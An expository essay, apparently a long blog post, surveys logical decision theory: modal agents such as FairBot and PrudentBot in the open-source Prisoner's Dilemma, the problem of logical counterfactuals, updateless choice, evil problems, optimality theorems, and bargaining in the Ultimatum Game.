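Like PrudentBot, the agent defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with FairBot, but its formula names no opponent. CooperateBot would cooperate whatever the agent did, so defecting gains a point. FairBot would cooperate if the agent cooperated and defect if it defected, so defecting loses a point. The agent is also unexploitable if its counterfactuals are certain as well as correct. If the opponent would defect against its cooperation, cooperating is worth 0 and defecting is worth at least 1, so the agent defects.

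FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the agent cooperates, so the row for FairBot assumes that if the agent's output were different, PA would prove different things. This is reasonable for a program that always finishes, because PA can trace the run and prove the result. But a program that cooperates exactly when PA is consistent gets 0 against FairBot, although it does cooperate.

The theorem on rank 0 agents does not apply here, because it assumes that the agent links moves to payoffs through what PA can prove. The symbol ▷ stands for some other link, under which "if I defect, I get 3" is true of CooperateBot and false of FairBot. A better conditional would have to provide this link, and the formula assumes that we already have such a conditional.

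In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) say they would like an operator that takes any logical sentence and works out what the world would be like if that sentence were true, but they don't know how to define one. They instead require someone to give the agent a diagram showing which facts depend on its algorithm's output. They say that working out such diagrams from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

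### One node for the algorithm

The diagrams come from *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010), which builds on the causal diagrams of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In Pearl's diagrams, each node stands for a fact and each arrow for a causal influence. To find out what an action would cause, one sets the value of the action's node directly, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged.

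The wiki entry *timeless decision theory* adds nodes to the diagram for the results of abstract computations, such as a sum nobody has worked out yet. The agent's decision becomes one of these nodes, and the agent sets the node for its algorithm's output instead of the one for its physical act. According to *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, the agent leaves everything upstream of the output as it is but recalculates everything downstream, even facts it has already observed.

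Yudkowsky and Soares use pocket calculators to explain the new kind of arrow. Two calculators of different designs, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but both displays depend on the same sum, so a single node for the sum has an arrow to each display. If both calculators are pink, no such node connects their colours, so the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris had been green.

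In a diagram of a match between exact copies, one node has an arrow to each player's move, so both moves change together. For the opponent that matches the agent 80% of the time, the diagram needs only one more node, for the chance event that decides whether it matches. Soares and Fallenstein draw this diagram but point out that producing it automatically is harder than detecting exact copies.

FairBot is harder still, because it searches for proofs about the agent instead of being a copy of the agent or running one. We can draw an arrow from the agent's output to "PA proves that the agent cooperates", and another from there to FairBot's move, but only because we have already worked out how FairBot behaves. Looking for the agent's code inside the opponent can't replace that analysis, because a CooperateBot could run a perfect copy of the agent and cooperate whatever the result.

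Another problem arises when two agents of different designs reason about each other. Each one's output depends on what it concludes about the other, so the natural diagram has arrows in both directions, but Pearl's method of recalculating everything downstream needs a diagram without loops. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt whether Pearl's framework can represent every dependence they need.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) extends the diagrams to include the mechanisms behind events, and compares the evidential, causal and functional theories in one framework. This makes the disagreement between the theories more precise, but someone still has to know what depends on what.

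When the world model includes the opponent, the programmer no longer has to think of a test like DefectBot, but must draw the right arrows or find a general method for drawing them.

### Does the supposition make sense?

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares say almost nothing about how to suppose that the algorithm outputs something different. He has three specific worries.

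The first comes from proofs by contradiction. A mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime accepts whatever follows, including a contradiction. If agents suppose false outputs in the same way, everything follows from them, which is the problem of spurious proofs again. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that falsely supposes its algorithm takes both boxes would have to accept that the opaque box is both empty and full.

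The second worry is that supposing a false output makes the agent's degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. The agent presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. But those axioms imply that the algorithm does not have this output, which the agent now rejects. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a standard theorem justifying expected-payoff reasoning also covers their theory, but Schwarz replies that the theorem assumes the laws of probability.

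Schwarz also asks whether the algorithm's outputs in other problems would stay the same if its output in one problem were different. This matters in a match with PrudentBot, which checks the agent's move against DefectBot as well. If supposing that the agent cooperates with PrudentBot also changed its move against DefectBot, the 2 in the table would be wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation must be a contradiction. An agent also needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a predictor would respond to a different output. But the twin prime conjecture is still unsettled, so the example doesn't cover an agent that has already proved what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein give a better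 example for that case, which is that much of the internet's encryption would fail if there were a fast method for solving a certain large class of puzzles (if P = NP). That seems true, and it would still seem true after someone proved that there is no such method. People evidently make such judgements, but nobody has written down the rule they use.

Schwarz's alternative is to suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which avoids mathematical falsehoods. The post *Decision theory* describes a similar idea, in which the agent supposes that its "innards" are different. This agent takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor scanned those innards before filling it.

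Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They object that the predictor predicts the function the agent actually uses, so the agent would have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like the new one, which is the original problem again.

This objection works better for some opponents than for others. FairBot reads whatever code it receives, so we can suppose that it received different code without supposing anything impossible. But "the kind of agent who cooperates with FairBot" includes both CooperateBot and the program that cooperates exactly when PA is consistent, and FairBot treats these two differently, so we still need to say which agent of that kind to imagine. Supposing different code works less well in a match between copies. If only this agent's code were different, the other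 player would no longer be a copy and nothing would make its move change, so the agent would defect. To get cooperation, the agent must suppose that the copy's code changes too, and then we must again ask what else changes with it.

Schwarz also thinks that functional decision theory supposes too much. In his example, someone knows that having a child would make his life miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not at all. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so it recommends having one. An agent that considered only the effects of its own act would not have a child and would be happier. A commenter replies that the story is inconsistent if father and son must choose alike, because someone further back would have had no such reason to have a child. Schwarz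 answers that he meant a strong but imperfect correlation. His version seems coherent, and it is awkward for the theory because the son already exists when he chooses.

### Are causal counterfactuals any better?

Defenders reply that causal decision theory also relies on imagined alternatives, because a deterministic agent can take only one physical act, just as its algorithm can have only one output. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any principled objection to "controlling" one's algorithm is also an objection to "controlling" one's act. Arbital adds that no alternative worlds exist against which to check either kind of counterfactual.

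We can check only one supposition, the one about the action the agent actually takes. In Arbital's example, two thirds of people take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, and a causal agent starts from that figure. It values taking both boxes at 2/3 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or about $667,667. It then takes both and gets $1,000, so its estimate for the action it chose was badly wrong. The agent could revise its estimate once it expected to take both boxes, but Arbital notes that in other problems, agents that keep revising this way can cycle between choices without settling on one.

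Schwarz denies that causal decision theory requires us to imagine anything impossible. When we ask what would happen if you took one box, we can imagine that your decision function also outputs one-boxing, rather than holding the function fixed while the act changes.

The defenders are right that both theories depend on suppositions that no one can observe, but the theories are not equally usable for someone who wants to build an agent. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that Pearl has explained how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, and that nobody has done the same for logical structure.

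### Choosing before looking

Functional decision theory also differs from causal decision theory in how it uses observations. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor, which is right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 in the first box on seeing both boxes full.

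An agent that sees two full boxes and then compares actions takes both, since that pays $1,000 more. But the policies compare differently:

- Take one box if both are full, and both boxes otherwise: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.
- Always take both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an agent that chooses a policy takes only one box, even when it can see the million. Such an agent is called updateless because it compares policies without first updating its beliefs on what it sees. It can still respond to what it sees, since a policy may assign different actions to different observations.

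The same reasoning implies that an agent should refuse blackmail. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer threatens by letter to ruin the agent, at a cost of $1,000,000, unless the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer sends the letter only after predicting that the agent will pay. If the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment with probability e, a policy of refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average. Refusing is the better policy as long as e is below 0.1%, and the agent refuses even after receiving the letter.

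Schwarz thinks this is insane. Once the letter has arrived, he says, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He agrees that anyone who can bind themselves in advance should do so, but says that a person who is bound no longer makes a decision. The updateless agent acts as if it had bound itself when it never did. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. But the question is easier for someone designing a program that others will read, because the designer chooses before anyone reads the code.

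An agent that chooses policies still needs logical counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a blackmailer who already has the agent's original source code. Nothing the agent does now can physically change that code, so an agent that scores policies by their causal effects still pays. In the open-source Prisoner's Dilemma, FairBot also already has the agent's code, so a causal agent would treat FairBot's move as fixed and defect, whether it was choosing actions or policies.

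Logical counterfactuals about single moves are not always enough either. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly use them for simplicity, but they prefer policies, and say that the difference matters only when several agents are involved. Suppose two programs, R₁ and R₂, each cooperate exactly when PA proves that the agent cooperates with both. If the agent expects to defect against R₂, cooperating with R₁ yields 0 and defecting yields 1, so it defects against R₁. The same reasoning then makes it defect against R₂. An agent that compares whole policies sees that cooperating with both yields 2 in each match.

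### An agent that can outreason its predictor

An updateless agent ignores its observations when it compares policies, but it can still lose because of what it deduces. Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem, called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. The predictor cannot run the agent's program to the end, but it can reason about the program in general terms. The agent can run the predictor's program and learn the prediction.

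Suppose the agent does this first. If the box is full, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both pays $1,000 instead of nothing. So the agent takes both in either case. The predictor can see this without simulating the agent, so it leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

Now suppose the agent chooses a plan before it runs the predictor's program, and the predictor fills the opaque box if and only if it finds a proof, within a generous limit, that the agent will take only that box. The agent has four possible plans for using the result of the simulation.

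| Plan | Opaque box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever the result | full | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes whatever the result | empty | $1,000 |
| Take one box if it is full, both if it is empty | full | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes if it is full, one if it is empty | empty | $0 |

Under the third plan, the agent takes one box exactly when the predictor has a proof that it will. The statement that the agent takes one box is then equivalent to its own provability, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem, the predictor finds a proof. Under the last plan, any such proof would make its own conclusion false, so no such proof exists. An agent that chooses a plan first picks one of the two that pay $1,000,000. The agent that deduced the prediction first was in effect following the second plan.

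An agent that uses proof-based decision theory can fail here even if it compares policies. While searching for proofs about them, it may prove that the box is empty. The prediction then looks like a fixed fact, and every policy that takes one box seems to pay nothing. The agent therefore has to set aside some of its deductions as well as its observations. It could still safely deduce the prediction if it didn't use the result to choose its policy.

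*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* discusses Slepnev's formal version, in which one player has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms. The stronger axioms might be those of ZFC, standard set theory, which proves that PA is sound. A proof-based agent takes one box or both depending on which player has which advantage.

The difference depends on whether the predictor can simulate the agent or the agent can simulate the predictor. If the predictor has enough computing power to trace the agent's whole run, its search for proofs in PA will find a proof of whatever the agent does. An agent that reasons in ZFC can prove this, and can also prove that the predictor makes no mistakes. It concludes that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. If the agent has more computing power instead, it can run the predictor's search to the end, and it takes both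 boxes for the reason given above.

The predictor's output would have been different if the agent's program had been one that provably takes one box. This is a reply to the objection that the predictor is no better than a rock with "both boxes" written on it, since the agent can calculate its output without considering its own choice. The looser standard of fairness that Arbital allows for proof-based theories also covers this problem, as it covers FairBot. This is a reply to the objection that the problem rewards a style of reasoning and not a choice, because the predictor can follow general arguments but not long simulations.

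### Does choosing first win FairBot's cooperation?

If we read "fill the box" as "cooperate", this predictor is FairBot with a limit on its search. An agent that deduces FairBot's move before choosing will defect, since defecting gives it one more point whatever that move is. FairBot then finds no proof of cooperation, and both get 1 point. If the agent instead decides to cooperate with FairBot and does so without reconsidering, its cooperation can be proved in PA by following its computation step by step. FairBot finds the proof, and both get 2 points.

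Choosing a policy first can restore cooperation with FairBot. The difficulty is defecting against CooperateBot as well, because the agent has to discover that CooperateBot will cooperate whatever the agent does. The obvious way is to deduce CooperateBot's move, but the same kind of deduction prevents cooperation with FairBot. An agent that commits before analysing its opponent at all can't tell CooperateBot from FairBot.

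A correct logical counterfactual would remove the difficulty, because however long the agent spent thinking, CooperateBot would cooperate under both suppositions and FairBot under only one. Without one, the agent needs a stopping point. It might run a logical inductor for n steps, choose a policy using the resulting probabilities, and then calculate only what it needs to carry out that policy. Ideally, n steps would be enough to recognise CooperateBot but too few to finish working out what FairBot does. This is similar to Explobot's pair of length limits, and convoluted code could defeat it in the same way.

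The formula does not determine n. If the predictor's search is limited, the agent must commit in a way that the predictor can verify within that limit. But the agent learns the limit by studying the predictor, which takes steps. The agent could choose a policy about how long to think, but it would have to decide how long to spend choosing that policy.

Committing early is also risky. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, due to Slepnev, in which a human and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human reasons that the agent will predict any number she writes, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, which is the best it can do, so it gets $1 and the human gets $9 even though the agent is the better predictor.

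The agent could commit first to writing 5, whatever it predicts the human will write. A human who understood this would write 5 too, and each would get $5. But a human who had already settled on 9 without thinking about the agent would leave both with nothing. Two players who rushed to commit to 9 would also get nothing, and functional decision theory has no rule for which of them should have waited.

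## How would one recognise the right theory?

If a proposed general rule mentions only the agent's own choices and their payoffs, tests of its form can show that it is natural, but not that it chooses as well as any rule could. No program can meet the most demanding standard, which is to get at least as high a payoff as any other program against every opponent.

For any program X, there is an opponent Y that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. X gets at most 1 against Y, while any other program that defects gets 3. Barasz and colleagues add that an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code, and that Luca Anderlini and David Canning had proved similar results earlier about machines that read each other's code.

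Y responds to the text of a program, which modal agents can't do. But even among modal agents, Barasz and colleagues found three obstacles to having one that does best against all the others.

### TrollBot, JustBot and WaitFairBot

TrollBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so it gets only 1 against TrollBot. Consider a foolish program that cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent defects. It cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, but that makes TrollBot cooperate with it. PA does not prove that TrollBot defects, so the program defects against TrollBot and gets 3.

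The same trick works against any modal agent. Suppose modal agents V and W make different moves against some modal agent M. By the method of levels, V's move against M stops changing at some level n, so PA+n proves what it is. We can write a modal agent that searches PA+n for a proof that its opponent makes this move against M, and cooperates if it finds one. V gets at least 2 from this agent, and W gets at most 1. So any modal agent that does at least as well as W against every modal opponent must make the same moves as W against all of them.

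A standard that considers only modal opponents can't rank FairBot above JustBot, which checks how its opponent plays against FairBot. Modal opponents play the same way against both, even though some other programs can exploit JustBot and none can exploit FairBot. Leaving out opponents that read code excludes Y, but it also excludes the programs that can exploit JustBot.

WaitFairBot is a family of programs, one for each whole number K. Writing □ᴷ for K boxes in a row, its formula is:

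WaitFairBot(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(WaitFairBot))

WaitFairBot defects at levels 0 to K. At each higher level, it cooperates only if X has cooperated at every level from K up to the one before. Barasz and colleagues say that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. They leave out the proof, but the levels show why this is true.

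1. Suppose X defects against DefectBot. Its move eventually stops changing, so X defects against DefectBot at every level from some level n upwards.
2. Choose K to be at least n. Below level K, WaitFairBot defects against everyone, as DefectBot does.
3. A modal agent's move at one level depends only on what happens at lower levels. So at level K, X makes the move it would make against DefectBot, and defects.
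4. WaitFairBot cooperates only if X cooperates at level K, so it defects at every level.

A FairBot that searches PA+(K+1) instead of PA does cooperate with WaitFairBot, but a WaitFairBot with a larger K then defeats that FairBot.

Barasz and colleagues think PrudentBot may be good enough for the modal agents one might expect to meet, and they don't expect TrollBot or JustBot to arise naturally. They don't know an elegant way to formalize this argument. WaitFairBot seems harder to dismiss, because even an opponent that nobody designed to cause trouble could be slow to show that it is willing to cooperate.

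### Problems that reward only the choice

Another approach is to judge a rule only on fair problems, but the definition of fairness varies between decision theories. Arbital points out that the definition in causal decision theory is narrower than the one in functional decision theory. Under the causal definition, a problem is fair if the result depends only on the agent's physical act, and causal agents do as well as anyone on such problems.

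Even so, a problem can look fair to a causal agent and unfair to an LDT agent. In Arbital's example, a powerful being would have bombed an orphanage two days ago if the LDT algorithm's output were to pick up a certain $20 bill. The being has no such policy towards causal agents. A causal agent picks up the bill and believes an LDT agent would have got the same result by picking it up too. To compare theories, we need a definition of fairness that doesn't depend on which theory we favour.

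Provability logic supplies one in the provably extensional problems described earlier, where PA proves that only the action matters. We can call these problems provably fair. If there are two actions and two payoffs, let a and b say that two agents take the first action, and let P(a) and P(b) say that they get the higher payoff. The condition is that PA proves:

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

This always holds if the agent's action appears in P only outside modal boxes. Newcomb's problem is therefore fair if the predictor simply runs the agent's program.

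### Evil problems

Every decision theory faces problems like those that defeat any fixed version of modal UDT. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, by drnickbone, presents such problems for timeless decision theory (TDT).

In one of them, the predictor in Newcomb's problem says it has already simulated a TDT agent facing the same choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took only that box. A TDT agent treats its own choice and the simulated one as a single output, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A causal agent can work out that the box is full, take both boxes, and get $1,001,000.

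Here is a version for any decision theory T that can be written in provability logic:

```
EvilProblem(agent):
    work out which action T takes in EvilProblem
    if the agent takes the same action, pay 5
    otherwise, pay 10
```

This definition is circular, but T refers to payoffs only inside boxes, so the fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one solution. The problem is fair because the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes. T always gets 5, and a program that always takes the other action gets 10.

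For example, let T be the version of modal UDT that searches for proofs in PA from the best payoff down, testing action 1 before action 2. The levels determine its choice.

| Level | □(action 1 pays 10) | □(action 2 pays 10) | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | 1 |
| 1 | false | true | 2 |
| 2 | false | false | 1 |
| 3 | false | false | 1 |

From level 2 upwards, the agent finds no proof that either action yields 10. It then proves that action 1 yields 5 and takes it, whereas a program that always takes action 2 gets 10.

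The agent could toss a coin whose result can't affect the problem's setup. That helps when there are only two actions, but not in a version with ten boxes, where the predictor puts the prize in the box that the simulated agent is least likely to choose, breaking ties by the lowest number. The simulated agent then wins at most 10% of the time, while a different kind of agent that can work out the prize's location always wins.

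One could still call such problems unfair because they single out one theory. *Problematic Problems for TDT* notes that causal decision theorists similarly complain that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. An agent using a slightly different version of TDT might avoid the problem by noticing that it is not the simulated agent, but each version would still face a corresponding problem.

I think evil problems show that no theory can be best on every fair problem, but they are only weak evidence against any particular theory T. The winning agent can work out T's choice before making its own, which T can't do. The winner therefore has more information, but doesn't necessarily use it better.

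### For each fair problem, some axioms

There is also a positive result, an earlier theorem that *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* starts from. For every provably fair problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT gets the best payoff any agent can get on that problem if it searches for proofs in PA plus φ.

The proof lets φ state what each action really pays.

1. In a fair problem, every agent that takes a given action gets the same payoff. Let φ list, for each action, the payoff of a program that always takes that action.
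2. Let u be the highest payoff on the list, and i an action that yields it. By fairness, PA plus φ proves "if I take action i, I get u".
3. Modal UDT searches from the best payoff down. Suppose it stopped earlier, at a proof that some action yields more than u. It would take that action, and since φ is true and PA is sound, it would get more than u.
4. No action pays more than u, so this can't happen. The search reaches u, and the agent gets it.

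In the evil problem above, φ only has to imply that T takes action 1. The table shows that T does this from level 2 upwards, so PA+2 proves that T takes action 1. A version of modal UDT that searches for proofs in PA+2 therefore finds a proof that action 2 yields 10, and takes action 2.

According to a comment on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Benja Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that consistency axioms are always enough. The sentence φ has a fixed meaning and contains only finitely many boxes, so its value stops changing at some level n. Since φ is true, PA+n proves it. A large enough n therefore removes the need to write a special axiom for each problem. The comment adds that the theorem should also hold for the version of modal UDT that uses the chicken rule.

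Every fair problem has a suitable n, but no single n works for all of them. The versions that search PA+2 and PA+1,000 each have their own evil problem. Adding all the consistency axioms at once would not help, because a problem could refer to the resulting agent too. Still, any n larger than the one a fair problem needs also works for that problem, so a designer could choose an enormous n and risk a worse result only on problems that need even stronger axioms.

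The restriction to fair problems is more serious, because it excludes FairBot, which cooperates with CooperateBot but not with a program that cooperates exactly when PA is consistent. Since FairBot cooperates exactly when □a is true, PA would have to prove the following for the problem to be provably fair:

(⊤ ↔ ¬□⊥) → (□⊤ ↔ □¬□⊥)

Here ⊤ stands for a sentence that is always true. The formula reduces to "if PA is consistent, then PA proves its own consistency", which is false by Gödel's second theorem.

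We could loosen the definition and call a problem fair if two agents get the same payoff whenever PA proves that they take the same action. Playing FairBot would then be fair, but the positive theorem would be false, because CooperateBot gets 2 from FairBot and no sound version of modal UDT does, whatever true axioms we add.

### Games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma

A theory might also be judged by whether it leads players to good outcomes in many games. FairBot and PrudentBot form a strong Nash equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which means that no group of players can all gain by changing strategies together. In *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner’s dilemma*, Alex Mennen asks how far this result extends to other games in which each player submits a modal agent and may choose it at random.

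Matching Pennies has no equilibrium. For any finite set of modal agents, some modal agent beats all of them. At each level, it makes the move that would have beaten its opponent's move at the level below, and it stops changing once all of those opponents have settled. A player who chooses at random from infinitely many agents still puts nearly all the probability on finitely many of them. Each player can therefore win almost every time against any given strategy, but they can't both do so at once.

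Letting the agents themselves randomise their moves solves this problem, because both can then show heads half the time. Mennen proves that when agents can do this, every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if its payoffs are algebraic numbers (solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients).

Randomising doesn't help in his next example. Three pirates each propose a way to divide ten gold coins. If at least two make the same proposal, they carry it out, and otherwise the coins go overboard. Whatever the three do, some pair could gain by agreeing to split the third pirate's share, so there is no strong Nash equilibrium. It seems unreasonable to blame a decision theory for this. A weaker standard is a Nash equilibrium that is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other strategies would make some player better off without making another worse off.

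Even this standard is awkward. Mennen changes the Prisoner's Dilemma so that defecting against a cooperator pays 10 instead of 3. Two PrudentBots still get 2 each and remain in equilibrium. But if each player chose CooperateBot or DefectBot with equal probability, both would average (2 + 0 + 10 + 1)/4 = 3.25. Choosing CooperateBot with probability 4/7 would raise this to 23/7, or about 3.29.

Modal agents can do even better by coordinating on who exploits whom. One player chooses at random between programs X₁ and X₂, and the other between Y₁ and Y₂. The table shows which player gets 10 in each match; the other gets 0.

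| | Y₁ | Y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | first player | second player |
| X₂ | second player | first player |

Both players average 5. Actions at level 0 never affect a real payoff, so the programs can use them as signals to coordinate. X₁ cooperates at level 0 and X₂ defects there. Y₁ cooperates if the signal was cooperation, Y₂ cooperates if it was defection, and the first player's program then does the opposite of its opponent.

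This pair of strategies is not an equilibrium, because the second player could submit DefectBot and exploit both X₁ and X₂. Mennen constructs an equilibrium that gives each player 5, but it uses an infinite series of programs, which test their opponents against earlier programs in the series. He also proves that if the agents' own moves are deterministic, an equilibrium can give either player more than 2 only if the players use agents of unlimited rank.

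PrudentBot's single test against DefectBot already looked unnatural, and this equilibrium needs an unlimited number of such tests. Requiring a rule to reach Pareto optimal equilibria between modal agents would push it away from considering only its own choices and payoffs.

*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner’s dilemma* leaves open whether every game has a Pareto optimal equilibrium when modal agents can randomise. Mennen had thought a negative answer would suggest that these agents work well only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He would be unsure what to conclude if the answer were yes but required unlimited rank. A commenter calls this whole line of research "increasingly deprecated" and prefers to study decision theory with logical inductors.

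One of Mennen's positive results generalises FairBot. It starts with an equilibrium and another outcome that is better for everyone. Each player submits a program that does its part in the better outcome if it proves that the others will do theirs, and otherwise plays its part in the original equilibrium. By Löb's theorem, all the programs do their parts in the better outcome. But someone must first choose that outcome, and all the programs must be written for the same one.

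### Do different cooperative programs get along?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, designers who work separately seem to aim for the same outcome. Oesterheld considers four programs: FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot, PrudentBot with his probability threshold θ, and CIMCIC ("Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation from the opponent"), which searches for a proof of that implication.

He proves that every pair of these programs cooperates and is a Nash equilibrium if θ is at most 1 − ε and ε is at most 2/3. The limit of 2/3 depends on his payoffs, and with the payoffs used here it is 1/2.

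Let a mean that FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot, and b that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot. FairBot's definition gives □b → a. The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so a → b. Together these give □b → b, so both cooperate by Löb's theorem. CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because it cooperates if it can prove a → b.

CliqueBot fails to cooperate with any of the four. Oesterheld calls the results reassuring, because proof-based and simulation-based programs cooperate without a shared design. The results are good evidence that cooperation does not require everyone to adopt one theory. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious target, whereas many other games have several good outcomes, and programs that prefer different ones may reach none of them.

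### Dividing ten dollars

In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer suggests how to divide $10 and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. If offers must be in whole dollars, a causal responder accepts $1, since $1 is better than nothing, so a causal proposer offers $1. According to Arbital, an LDT agent that plays a causal agent can be expected to end up with $9 in either role, if each knows the other's code.

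When two LDT agents play, the rule "choose the policy with the best payoff" does not determine how they divide the money. The responder wants to be known for refusing anything below $9, and the proposer wants to be known for never offering more than $1. If both adopt these policies, they get nothing, although any division from $1 to $9 would have been better for both.

Arbital suggests a compromise. Suppose the responder considers $5 a fair share. If it refused every lower offer, it would get nothing from a proposer who thought that $4.99 was fair. If it accepted every lower offer, proposers would predict this and offer less. So it accepts $5 or more, and accepts a lower offer of q dollars with probability:

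p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

The responder accepts an offer of $4 with probability (5/6)^1.01, or about 83%. The proposer keeps $6 if the responder accepts, so its expected payoff is 0.832 × $6 = $4.99, slightly less than the $5 it would get by offering half. Lower offers make both players worse off.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
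| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

If the exponent were exactly 1, the proposer would expect $5 from every offer up to $5. Raising it to 1.01 makes every offer below $5 slightly less profitable than offering $5, and players with slightly different ideas of fairness still reach a deal most of the time.

The formula assumes that $5 is fair. Arbital mentions the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing joint gains, as one reason to choose $5, but says that deriving fairness from first principles is an open problem. If both players thought they deserved $6, the proposer would offer $4. A responder using the same kind of formula with $6 as its fair share would accept with probability (4/6)^1.01, or about 66%. The players would lose the whole $10 about a third of the time, even though both followed the same rule.
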